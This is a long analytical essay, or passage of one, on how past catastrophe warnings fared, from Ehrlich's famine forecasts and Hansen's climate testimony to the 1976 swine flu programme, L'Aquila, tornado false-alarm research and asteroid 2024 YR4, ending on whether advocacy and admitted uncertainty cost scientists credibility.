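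Ehrlich was nearly right about population. He expected the 1968 population of 3.5 billion to double in about 35 years, and it took 43. He was wrong about food. The plant breeder Norman Borlaug had developed short-stemmed wheat in Mexico that could carry a heavy head of grain without falling over, so farmers could give it much more fertiliser. India imported the seed in bulk in 1966, and its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

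Forty years later Ehrlich told Publishers Weekly that this "green revolution" had been more successful than he and his wife Anne, who worked on the book with him, had expected. He also maintained that his most lurid passages were scenarios that critics had mistaken for predictions. He was partly right. Motherboard attributes to *The Population Bomb* a forecast that 65 million Americans would die of hunger, but the figure comes from an imaginary history that Ehrlich wrote two years after the book, looking back from 2000. But the sentence about the 1970s was a plain prediction.

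The prevention paradox doesn't excuse Ehrlich's failed forecast either. India had bought its seed two years before the book came out, and most of the people who would need feeding in the 1970s were already alive, so lower birth rates could not have made much difference in time. Ehrlich had also ruled out this defence himself by writing that no crash programme would work.

### The bet with Julian Simon

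Julian Simon, the economist who later misquoted Stephen Schneider, thought people would find or invent substitutes for whatever became scarce. In 1980 he offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues accepted and chose five metals: copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. They bought $200 worth of each on paper. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference; if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would.

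The world's population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms, so Ehrlich lost the bet and sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

The bet was a poor test of whether population growth would cause a catastrophe. Metal prices had been high in 1980, and economists who later reran the bet for every ten-year period since 1900 found that Ehrlich would have won about six times in ten. But Ehrlich had chosen both the metals and the length of the bet. In 1995 he and Schneider proposed another bet on fifteen environmental trends, including global temperature. Simon refused because he was willing to bet on human welfare but not on the state of the atmosphere. Ehrlich would have won on temperature.

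Losing did not hurt Ehrlich much among scientists, who gave him the Crafoord Prize for ecology the same year. The public was less forgiving. Noahpinion's *Why Paul Ehrlich got everything wrong* describes the ridicule when *60 Minutes* interviewed him at 90 about the loss of wildlife, a subject much closer to his own research than famine.

### What population control did

The population scare mostly harmed poor people. During India's state of emergency, from 1975 to 1977, officials sterilised more than 8 million people in a single year. They threatened many with the loss of pay, rations or housing, and well over a thousand people died after the operations. Ehrlich had wanted the United States to help India sterilise every man with three or more children, which he called "coercion in a good cause" in *The Population Bomb*.

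India had run a family planning programme since 1952, and President Johnson had already used food aid to press for a stronger one, so it would be wrong to blame the book for the policy. Ehrlich probably made coercion seem respectable to educated people in rich countries. Almost any measure looks merciful if hundreds of millions are about to starve, so an exaggerated warning can do more harm when people believe it than when they dismiss it.

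### The Limits to Growth

In 1972 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led by Donella and Dennis Meadows, published *The Limits to Growth*. Their computer model, World3, projected population, industrial output, food, pollution and the stock of nonrenewable resources to the year 2100. Each affected the others. More industry meant more food, for example, but it also used up resources and caused pollution, which reduced harvests.

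The group ran the model under a dozen sets of assumptions. In the "standard run", which assumed no major change in behaviour, growth continued into the twenty-first century. Industry then spent more and more of its capital on extracting poorer ores until output collapsed, and population fell decades later. When the group doubled the assumed resources, pollution caused the collapse instead. There was no collapse in other runs, where people limited births and investment early enough. The group wrote that these results were predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word".

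Many people nevertheless remember the book for predicting that oil would run out in 1992. The date comes from a table of known reserves. If reserves would last *s* years at the current rate of use, and use grows by a fraction *r* each year, they will last

T = ln(1 + *rs*) / *r*

years. For oil, *s* was 31 and *r* was 0.039, which gives 20 years. Critics added 20 to 1972. But the next column of the same table assumed five times the known reserves, and gave 50 years. Known reserves are only what companies have so far found and can profitably extract, so they usually grow. The standard run did not use the 20-year figure at all. It assumed enough resources for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use.

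*The Limits to Growth* made only one claim with a deadline: if trends continued, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, by 2072, and population and industry would probably decline suddenly. Economists objected that its model, World3, had no prices, which in real markets encourage people to look for more of a scarce material or do without it. Hansen (2024), in *Dry Gets Drier, Wet Gets Wetter, Storms Get Stronger*, agrees that the book gave too little weight to technology, but notes that much of the data since then still fits its business-as-usual runs. This fit is weak support for the claim, because several runs that don't end in collapse look much like the ones that do until about now.

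Like *The Population Bomb*, such models could lead to bad policy. According to the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, the Chinese missile scientist Song Jian learned of similar population modelling on a visit to Europe in 1978, and his projections helped persuade China's leaders to adopt the one-child policy. Other scholars think the leaders had mostly decided already.

### What Hansen told the Senate

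Before 1988 most Americans had not thought much about global warming. In a 1981 survey cited by the American Institute of Physics, only 38 per cent had heard or read of the greenhouse effect. On 23 June 1988, during a severe heatwave and drought, Hansen, who directed a NASA climate institute in New York, told a Senate committee that global warming had begun. In another poll that September, 58 per cent had heard or read of the greenhouse effect.

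Hansen (1988), in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, drew three conclusions with different degrees of confidence. First, the earth was warmer than at any time since measurements began. Second, he was 99 per cent confident that the warming was real, and he could link it to the greenhouse effect "with a high degree of confidence", but gave no number for that link. Third, his model suggested that the greenhouse effect was beginning to make hot summers more likely.

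The 99 per cent therefore referred to whether the warming was a trend or a chance fluctuation. Temperatures had risen to about 0.4°C above the 1950 to 1980 average, three times the usual year-to-year variation of about 0.13°C. Hansen put the probability of that happening by chance at about 1 per cent. The Associated Press reported instead that there was only a 1 per cent chance he was wrong about the cause. The next year, Schneider used his testimony to Congress, *Global Warming*, to defend Hansen against people who had misunderstood him, but he too attached the 99 per cent to the greenhouse effect.

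Many scientists were annoyed. On the morning of the hearing, a senior NASA scientist told a meeting that "no respectable scientist" would claim to have detected man-made warming. Hansen, who was there writing his testimony, replied that he knew one who was about to. Hansen (2021), in *1988*, also recalls that the weather forecaster Jerome Namias went "on the warpath" at the National Academy of Sciences because he believed Hansen had blamed the drought on the greenhouse effect. Hansen had said that nobody could blame a specific drought on it, but he had also speculated about why his model produced hot, dry weather in the Midwest, and he later called that speculation a mistake. When a colleague asked him for a clarification to read to the academy, he refused, partly because admitting a flaw might make the news and weaken his main point.

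Three months later, researchers traced the drought to unusual temperatures in the Pacific, and newspapers announced that the greenhouse effect was not responsible after all. Schneider called this an artificial debate, because no qualified scientist he knew of had ever blamed the greenhouse effect for the drought. He disagreed with Hansen about timing and confidence, and thought it would still take another decade or two to be sure that the warming signal had appeared.

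Hansen turned out to be right. *30 years after Hansen's testimony* (2018), published on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, compares the temperature record with later simulations that include only natural influences. Temperatures in every year after 1985 lie far outside the simulated range, even with double the allowance for natural variation. But nobody had those simulations in 1988, and the post concedes that Hansen was taking a risk. A cautious colleague could reasonably have wanted more evidence.

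### Three scenarios

Hansen's model could not predict how much gas people would release, so he ran it with three different assumptions. Scenario A had fast growth in emissions, B had slower growth, and C had drastic cuts. RealClimate compares the results with what happened:

| | Warming per decade, 1984–2017 | Heating effect of the assumed gases |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 0.33°C | Nearly double the real one |
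| Scenario B | 0.28°C | 20–30% too high |
| Scenario C | 0.16°C | About 40% too low |
| Observed | 0.19–0.21°C | |

In his scientific paper, Hansen called scenario B "perhaps the most plausible", but it was clearly too warm. This was mainly because he had designed the scenarios in 1983, before the Montreal Protocol, and assumed that CFCs, which also trap heat, would keep increasing. His overestimate was therefore partly due to the success of Rowland and Molina's warning. Reducing B's warming trend to match the actual greenhouse gases gives 0.20 to 0.22°C per decade, very close to the observed warming. His model was probably also a little too sensitive. It warmed by 4.2°C when carbon dioxide doubled, whereas the best current estimate is about 3°C.

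Hansen gave his critics an opening by describing Scenario A to the senators as "business as usual". In 1998 the climatologist Patrick Michaels showed Congress Hansen's graph with the other two scenarios erased and said the forecast had been wrong by 300 per cent. That was misleading, but anyone who had heard only Hansen's testimony might well have thought Scenario A was the forecast.

### A test of old climate models

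Hansen's was one of many early forecasts, and a single success could be luck. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues tested 17 projections of global temperature published from 1970 to 2001. They compared each with the temperatures measured after its publication, up to 2017 at the latest. They counted a projection as consistent if its trend matched the observed trend within the uncertainty in both.

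Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the observed warming. Of the other seven, four had projected too much warming and three too little. Hausfather and colleagues then tested the physics separately from the assumptions about emissions. For each projection, they calculated the warming per unit of extra heating, scaled it to a doubling of carbon dioxide, and compared it with the same ratio in the real world. By this measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations, including Hansen's Scenario B, which had overestimated the warming since 1988 by about 54 per cent. They found no systematic bias in either direction.

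This is better evidence than any other catastrophe warning can offer, but some of the tests were easy to pass. Over a short period, natural variation is large compared with the trend, so a mediocre projection can still count as "consistent". Several models from the 1970s also got the right temperature because two errors cancelled out. They ignored the time the oceans take to warm, which made their projections too hot, and left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made them too cool. One of the four researchers, Gavin Schmidt, ran Hansen's old institute and defended him on RealClimate, but the team published its data and code, so anyone can check the result.

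The test also covered only the earth's average surface temperature. It did not cover harvests, migration or war, which are the consequences most people have in mind when they call climate change a catastrophe.

### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists are biased towards understatement, although critics have accused them of alarmism since the 1980s. The paper calls this bias "erring on the side of least drama". In its account, scientists admire restraint, so they demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a dull one. They also know that colleagues who sound alarmed are treated badly, and the paper gives Schneider as an example.

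Their evidence comes mostly from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research:

- In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year. Between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3.
- Arctic summer sea ice shrank in 2007 to below the worst case in the models the IPCC had just assessed.
- Thawing permafrost could release large amounts of greenhouse gas, but none of the IPCC's projections had included it.

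Governments can also make warnings more cautious. They approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which gives reluctant governments a chance to soften the wording. In 1989 the White House budget office inserted a paragraph in Hansen's written testimony telling senators to treat his results as estimates "and not as reliable predictions". This backfired when Hansen told Senator Al Gore. The story reached the front page of the *New York Times*, and the censorship got far more attention than the science would have.

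The main objection to Brysse and colleagues is that a forecast can be too low for reasons other than the forecaster's caution. In 2019 the journalist Eugene Linden wrote that scientists had badly underestimated climate change. Several scientists rejected the charge in Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*. Alexis Berg of Harvard replied that warming had kept pace with the projections, and that ice had melted faster than expected essentially because researchers had known so little about it. Lauren Simkins, who studies ice sheets, denied that the IPCC had underestimated anything on purpose. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, overestimated warming, projecting 0.3°C per decade under business as usual.

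Some of the examples also look weaker now. Brysse and colleagues noted that carbon dioxide emissions were following the IPCC's highest scenarios, but emissions later grew more slowly. Pielke complains in *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?* that a prominent 2022 paper on extreme warming relied on an old upper estimate of 3.9°C by 2100 when a newer one gave 2.9°C. Arctic sea ice reached another record low in 2012, then went more than a decade without setting a new one.

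Scientists have both understated and overstated the loss of Arctic sea ice. The IPCC's models underestimated how fast the ice was disappearing, while the Cambridge physicist Peter Wadhams told reporters in 2012 that the summer ice might be gone within four years, which didn't happen. A committee has to agree on a text, so its members tend to leave out whatever they can't quantify. A scientist talking to a reporter doesn't need anyone's agreement, and an extreme claim is more likely to get into print than a moderate one. The idea of least drama therefore plausibly describes some official assessments, particularly on ice, but not scientists in general.

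### The glacier error and the stolen emails

The IPCC's best-known mistake was an exaggeration. In its 2007 volume on the impacts of climate change, it called the chance that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 "very high". This was physically impossible, because many of them are hundreds of metres thick and lose less than a metre a year on average. The IPCC had taken the date from a campaign group's report, which was based on a magazine interview. When an Indian government study cast doubt on the claim in 2009, the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, called the study "voodoo science". The IPCC admitted the error two months later.

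The date did not appear in the summary for governments or in the volume on physical science, which glaciologists had written. Brysse and colleagues restrict their argument mainly to that volume, so the mistake doesn't refute them, but it does suggest that the chapters on consequences had weaker safeguards. Pachauri made things worse by attacking a critic who was right.

In November 2009, weeks before a climate summit in Copenhagen, someone published more than a thousand emails stolen from the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit. In one, the unit's director, Phil Jones, described using a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in temperatures estimated from tree rings, which diverge from thermometer readings after about 1960. Jones had replaced the later tree-ring data with thermometer readings on a graph for a report cover. Several inquiries cleared the scientists of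 fabricating anything. But the university's own inquiry found that the graph was misleading without an explanation, and criticised the unit for resisting requests for its data.

Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues at Yale compared national surveys from before and after the affair. The share of Americans who thought global warming was happening fell from 71 per cent in late 2008 to 57 per cent in January 2010. Trust in scientists fell mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic values, and Americans as a whole still trusted scientists more than any other source on global warming.

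The emails can't explain most of the fall in belief. The Pew Research Center had found a similar drop, also from 71 to 57 per cent, by October 2009, the month before the emails came out. The recession and Republican opposition to a climate bill are more likely causes. The affair probably gave people who already doubted the scientists a reason to distrust them, but changed few other people's minds.

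### Dates that have expired

*Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) collected 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe going back to 1970. The predicted dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020. Scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other forecasters, but forecasts that mentioned it had a smaller presence online. The public therefore mostly sees the overconfident ones. Rode and Fischbeck argue that repeated, visible failures can damage trust in the underlying science.

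Not all 48 forecasts can be counted as failures. Some gave a deadline for action, such as ten years to cut emissions before disaster became unavoidable, and the world's survival past that deadline doesn't refute them. The collection also couldn't include a correct forecast of the end of civilisation, because nobody would be left to compile it. But some forecasters repeated the same ten-year deadline every ten years, which invites disbelief. People who attach dates to AI warnings risk the same reaction.

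Predicted dates usually go wrong because the forecaster has to be right about everything that affects the timing. Ehrlich needed to know how fast farmers would adopt new wheat, and Hansen needed to know what diplomats would do about CFCs. Social consequences are even harder to predict, because people who see a shortage coming change what they grow, buy and invent. Scientists can establish a mechanism without predicting any of this. Physicists could measure in a laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and chemists could measure how chlorine reacts with ozone, so those parts of the warnings stayed sound even as the numerical estimates changed.

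A conditional forecast with a range is also less likely to be proved wrong, but this can be because the range is too wide. In 1989 Schneider forecast 1 to 10°C of warming by the end of the 21st century, which almost any outcome would satisfy. When he was more specific, he overstated the warming. He called several degrees within 50 years "a better-than-even bet", but at the current rate the rise from 1989 to 2039 will be a little over one degree. The Franck committee correctly predicted when the first foreign atomic bomb would be built, because it was estimating how long competent engineers would take to repeat what others had already done.

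Scientists can justify action without an extreme forecast. An essay in Asterisk argues that uncertainty about the damage from three or four degrees of warming is reason enough to cut emissions, much as people insure a house without predicting a fire. Rode and Fischbeck advise making smaller, shorter-term predictions first, so that the public can judge the forecasters' accuracy. Climate scientists can do this because the earth warms a little every decade. Sagan had no smaller nuclear winters against which to check his forecasts, and when he did make a short-term prediction, about the smoke from Kuwait's oil wells, it failed within months.

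## Can a true warning be told from a false alarm, and what does a false alarm cost?

Few people who warn of catastrophe have a checkable record of forecasts, so officials and the public have to judge a warning by what they can see at the time, such as who is giving it and on what evidence. Some of these features have correlated with being right in the past, but only weakly, so anyone who acts on serious warnings will sometimes act on false ones. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much the precautions cost, what harm they do, and how much a false alarm makes people ignore the next warning.

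### Mazur's 31 scares

The sociologist Allan Mazur, in *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), looked for early signs that could separate true health warnings from false ones. He took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971, including DDT, fluoridated water, birth control pills and nuclear testing, from a collection Edward Lawless published in 1977. Using some thirty years of later science, Mazur classed 18 of the warnings as true and 13 as false. He then compared what people could have seen at the start: where the news came from, what biases its main backers had, and how the press covered it.

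The source of a warning was the best clue to whether it was true. Warnings that reached the press as ordinary research from a recognised scientific institution proved true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen groups. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they did not come amid a run of other health scares, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in *Resources*, the magazine of the think tank that published the book. Hyped warnings were no more or less likely to be true than others.

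DDT was an important exception, because both of Mazur's signs wrongly suggested a false alarm. Rachel Carson, who made the case against DDT in *Silent Spring*, was writing as a journalist and a citizen. Her book came out soon after a false alarm about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about the drug thalidomide.

Mazur had only 31 cases, and no separate ones on which to test the pattern he found. He also relied on scientific consensus to decide which warnings were true, which may favour claims that began in scientific institutions. The older warnings about catastrophe fit his pattern unevenly. Rowland and Molina published in *Nature* before they campaigned against CFCs, and Sagan went to *Parade* before *Science*, as Mazur might have predicted. But the letter about gene splicing came from leading laboratories and was mostly a false alarm.

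### Four mistakes out of 88

Critics of environmental regulation often say that governments act on imaginary dangers. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter written for the European Environment Agency, checked 88 cases in which somebody had made that complaint. (This is Steffen Foss Hansen, not the climatologist.) They accepted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if a government had acted and later evidence gave at least 67 per cent confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. Their list of verdicts adds up as follows:

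| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 |
| The critics had considered only one of several risks | 7 |
| The dispute was about trading one risk for another | 6 |
| Genuine false positive | 4 |

The four genuine mistakes were the 1976 swine flu programme, US warning labels on saccharin, limits on irradiating food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false positives is misplaced.

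Their figures can't support such a general conclusion. Most of the 88 cases came from a few books by critics of regulation, so the figures measure how often those critics were right rather than how often regulators are wrong. The definition also excludes many false warnings. The 11 unregulated alarms include the claims that coffee causes pancreatic cancer and that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Hansen and Tickner call the cranberry scare unsettled, although Mazur counted it as false. *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) objected that they had labelled some highly uncertain risks "real", for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious upper limits as true values.

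They published the whole list so that others could reclassify the cases. Of the 32 cases where they thought the science had settled whether the risk was real, 4 were false alarms, or one in eight. Mazur found 13 out of 31. The gap comes mostly from what each study counted, and neither figure reliably predicts how likely a new warning is to be false.

### Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras

Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism adviser, had warned about al-Qaeda before the attacks of 2001. In *Warnings* (2017), he and R.P. Eddy studied experts whom officials had ignored before disasters such as Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear accident. They called these experts Cassandras, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed.

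Clarke and Eddy used these cases to draw up a "Cassandra coefficient", a list of 24 factors under four headings: the warning, the decision-makers, the person giving the warning and the critics. In an account for Big Think, Clarke gives the most weight to the person. He describes a Cassandra as a recognised expert who works from data, has typically never predicted a disaster before, and feels personally responsible for speaking up. He also asks whether critics dispute the data or just dismiss the warning. In *Warnings*, a review of the book, Garber (2017) notes that Clarke and Eddy meant the list as an aid to judgement, not a formula.

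The trouble is that they built it from warnings they already knew to be right. A feature helps to identify true warnings only if it is less common among false ones. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds that the warning is true, given the feature = odds beforehand × (share of true warnings with the feature ÷ share of false warnings with it)

If 80 per cent of the people who gave true warnings and 80 per cent of those who gave false ones were recognised experts with data, the fraction equals 1 and the feature doesn't help us tell true warnings from false ones. Berg and his colleagues would have scored well as Cassandras. Several of the 24 factors, such as an event that has never happened before or an expert with an off-putting personality, help explain why officials ignore a warning but have little bearing on whether it is true.

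Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, written by a professional investor, applies the list to one of the book's own examples, the warnings about Bernard Madoff's fraud, and finds that they rank as a fairly low priority. The reviewer ignores most people who predict a company's collapse because it is too hard to tell which of them are right.

Having the list has not obviously improved Clarke's own judgement. In 2017 he told an audience that the sea could rise 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075, according to MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*. Even 6 metres by 2075 would require a rise of about 100 millimetres a year, some thirty times the rate measured between 1993 and 2006.

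One of Clarke's tests is more promising. He says Cassandras give their data to other experts and ask to be proved wrong, which is riskier for someone with a weak case. Rowland and Molina went further by publishing the chlorine nitrate result that weakened their own forecast.

### When a 5 per cent chance is enough

Nobody needs to know that a warning is true before acting on it. If *p* is the probability of the disaster, *L* the loss that action would avoid and *C* the cost of acting, then acting pays on average when

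*p* × *L* > *C*

*L* is only the avoidable part of the loss. A precaution that would prevent a tenth of the damage gets credit for a tenth.

Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would avoid a loss of $100 million, and the chance of disaster is 5 per cent. The expected saving is $5 million, so the precaution is worth buying. A government that faced twenty such threats would spend $20 million and save $100 million on average, but on average nineteen of the twenty precautions would prove unnecessary. If the chance of disaster is *p*, there are (1 − *p*)/*p* false alarms for every true one. The precaution in this example breaks even at a 1 per cent chance, where there are 99 false alarms for every true one. So a long list of false alarms, including some of the warnings about the year-2000 bug, does not by itself show that acting on them was foolish.

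The same arithmetic makes exaggeration hard to detect. Suppose someone issues twenty warnings, each giving a 5 per cent chance of disaster. The probability that no disaster happens is 36 per cent if that figure is right and 90 per cent if the real chance is 0.5 per cent. Twenty warnings without a disaster are therefore only about two and a half times as likely from someone who exaggerates tenfold as from an honest forecaster, which is weak evidence of exaggeration.

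A false alarm may also make people ignore later warnings. If that damage is worth *K*, the condition becomes

*p* × *L* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *K*

With the figures above, acting still pays as long as *K* is below about $4.2 million. Estimating *K* requires evidence about how people behave after false alarms.

### Price's low bar

The philosopher Huw Price (2024) applies similar reasoning to public debate in *Big bang, low bar*. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was responding to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and concentrate on present harms. In his view, the heavier burden of proof falls on people who want to dismiss an extinction risk, and they have to be extremely sure. He compares this to an emergency room, where doctors admit many patients who turn out to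 be well so as not to miss a heart attack. He doubts that *Nature*'s editors had the expertise to be that sure.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about frozen seals. NASA's managers were aiming for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. Its engineers put the risk at about one in 100, and the shuttles had two fatal failures in 135 flights. For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation's record, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

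One objection to a low bar for taking warnings seriously is that every warning would meet it. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. A stranger threatens terrible harm unless you hand over your wallet, and if the harm is large enough, even a minuscule chance that the threat is real seems to justify complying. Price answers that we should rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, and that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny.

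The second half of that answer assumes that the claimed probabilities deserve some weight, which the sceptics dispute. The first half is better, but it depends heavily on telling good experts from bad ones, and Mazur's pattern is too loose to do that reliably.

Price's argument supports discussing a danger much more strongly than it supports acting on it. Discussion takes little effort, so *C* is small and a low probability is enough to justify it. Halting a technology could make *C* very large, and the halt might bring serious dangers of its own, which by the same argument would also need to be taken seriously at a low probability.

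### The 1976 swine flu programme

In late January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. Hansen and Tickner explain why such a small outbreak worried experts. New strains tended to appear at the end of one flu season and return in force the next. According to one theory, major epidemics came every eleven years, and according to another, deadly strains came back after sixty or seventy years.

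David Sencer, who directed the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended enough vaccine for the whole population. On 24 March President Ford met leading scientists, who unanimously backed the plan, and he then asked Congress for $135 million. The White House budget office had asked how likely an epidemic was, but nobody seems to have given Ford a number. In a history the government later commissioned, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reported that advisers' private estimates had ranged from about 2 to 20 per cent.

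Hansen and Tickner cite figures that put the cost to the United States at $7 billion for the 1957 pandemic and $3.9 billion for the 1968 one. If vaccination could prevent half of such a loss, a $135 million programme would break even at a pandemic probability of roughly 4 to 7 per cent. Some of the experts' private estimates were probably below that range and some well above it, so their unanimous vote hid a disagreement that could have changed the decision.

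One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the flu reappeared. Sencer and a few colleagues dismissed the idea during a break in a meeting, because the flu might spread faster than anyone could distribute the doses. They had some reason to worry, since in 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the available vaccine before the massive outbreaks began. But the programme also continued despite evidence that the new strain was mild. When British researchers infected six volunteers with it, four had minor symptoms and two had none.

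About 40 million Americans received the swine flu vaccine. By mid-December the CDC had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis, six of them fatal. Between one in 100,000 and one in 200,000 vaccinated people had developed the disease, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The CDC suspended the programme, and swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter.

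More than 4,100 lawsuits followed. The government paid $83 million in compensation. Including legal fees, the lawsuits probably cost about as much as the roughly $100 million it had spent directly on the programme. Sencer lost his job, but the country gained a national system for tracking disease.

If the pandemic had come, flu would have killed tens of thousands of people, and few would have remembered the Guillain-Barré cases. Hansen and Tickner think that even with hindsight the decision was not obviously wrong. That is a fairer judgment of the decision to make the vaccine, which could not wait, than of the decision to start injecting millions of healthy people in the autumn, when there had been no second outbreak.

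### The reassurance at L'Aquila

Italian officials made the opposite mistake in 2009. Small tremors had been shaking L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, for months, and a laboratory technician had alarmed residents with earthquake predictions based on radon gas. On 31 March the government's commission on major risks met in the city. Shortly before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of civil protection, told a television interviewer there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. He agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine.

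The idea about energy was wrong, because a swarm of small tremors makes a large earthquake somewhat more likely. At the meeting, the scientists said that a large earthquake was improbable but that they couldn't rule it out. They did not correct De Bernardinis in public. On 6 April an earthquake killed 309 people. Some local families customarily spent the night outdoors after strong tremors, and relatives testified that the official reassurance had persuaded victims to stay inside.

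In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Many scientists abroad protested that nobody can predict earthquakes, but the case was mainly about careless reassurance. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years.

Even with the tremors, the chance of a large earthquake in any given week was probably below 1 per cent. Those odds would have made it hard to justify evacuating a city of 70,000 people for weeks, but a family could reasonably have chosen to spend a night in the car, since that is little trouble. De Bernardinis took that choice away from people by telling them there was no danger.

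### Do people stop listening?

Tornado warnings provide the best data for measuring the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to warnings after earlier false alarms. The National Weather Service issues them to Americans often, and about three-quarters are false.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado). Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance from the average), expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher and injuries 14 to 32 per cent higher. The study used casualty records, which do not show whether anyone ignored a warning.

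In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people within a month of a severe storm what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves. The researchers estimated that a false-alarm ratio ten percentage points higher cut the odds of taking any protective action by about 18 per cent.

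People hardly seemed to notice the false alarms. About 65 per cent rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false alarms. These ratings also did not predict what people did, though they should have if false alarms discourage people by making them distrust warnings. Something else about those counties may explain part of the result, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution.

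A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and did not find the effect. The actual share of warnings that were false in a county did not predict whether people there took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more inclined to act. But the average respondent lived in a county where nearly 90 per cent of warnings had been false, so the survey provides little evidence about people who are used to reliable warnings.

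Researchers can control the number of false alarms in a laboratory. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants decide, night after night, whether to salt a town's roads or risk ice. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, some participants received 45 recommendations to salt, of which 29 (64 per cent) were false alarms, while others received 56, of which 38 (68 per cent) were false. The second group trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less often and made worse decisions. LeClerc and Joslyn called the effect moderate. Lim and colleagues note that making false alarms rarer did not significantly improve compliance.

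The effect is therefore probably real but modest, and it may depend on why the alarm was false. Some of the people Trainor and colleagues surveyed described a false alarm as a reasonable warning about something that happened not to occur, while others saw it as incompetence or even lying. Nautilus describes a false alarm of the second kind in Carnation, Washington, where a crew working on an emergency siren accidentally set it off for more than 40 minutes. Seven more followed within four years, leaving residents with lingering stress and anxiety. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be transparent, because this can reduce scepticism about the warning and its source.

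These tornado studies may not apply to catastrophe warnings. One agency issues all the tornado warnings, and most people can reach shelter in minutes, whereas catastrophe warnings come years apart, from different scientists, about different dangers. Ehrlich's failed famine predictions may have made people discount later warnings from climatologists, and critics now accuse AI researchers of raising false alarms. But research on tornadoes can't show how far distrust spreads from one subject to another.

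### The asteroid that missed

In 2025 astronomers showed that scientists can publish a small chance of disaster and then withdraw it. In late December 2024 a telescope in Chile had discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across, which was big enough to devastate a city and might hit the earth on 22 December 2032. NASA posted the probability online and updated it as new observations came in. It passed 1 per cent in late January and peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an asteroid of that size or larger. Less than a week later it was about 0.004 per cent.

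Better measurement caused both the rise and the sudden fall. Astronomers knew only that the asteroid would be somewhere along a narrow strip of space that crossed the earth on the day. If every point on a strip 1.27 million kilometres long is equally likely, the earth, which is 12,700 kilometres wide, covers 1 per cent of it. If new observations shorten the strip to 420,000 kilometres and it still crosses the earth, the probability of impact rises to 3 per cent, although the asteroid has not changed course. One more improvement usually leaves the earth outside the strip, and the probability drops to almost nothing.

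Astronomers had explained this in advance and said that the estimated chance of impact would probably fall sharply, as it did. They also had more time than the flu experts of 1976. Vaccine makers had to start in the spring to have doses ready by autumn, but nobody had to decide whether to build a spacecraft to deflect 2024 YR4 before better measurements arrived.

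## Does taking a side, or admitting uncertainty, cost scientists their credibility?

Astronomers could publish their doubts about 2024 YR4 fairly safely, because nobody was campaigning against them and they weren't asking anyone to act. Scientists who warn about the climate or a new technology often fear that people will stop believing them if they recommend a policy or admit what they don't know. Researchers have found in experiments that doing either usually does little harm to scientists' credibility. Scientists lose more credibility when they show support for a political party or recommend a remedy that many people dislike. Vague statements of uncertainty do more harm than precise ones, and open disagreement among experts almost never helps.

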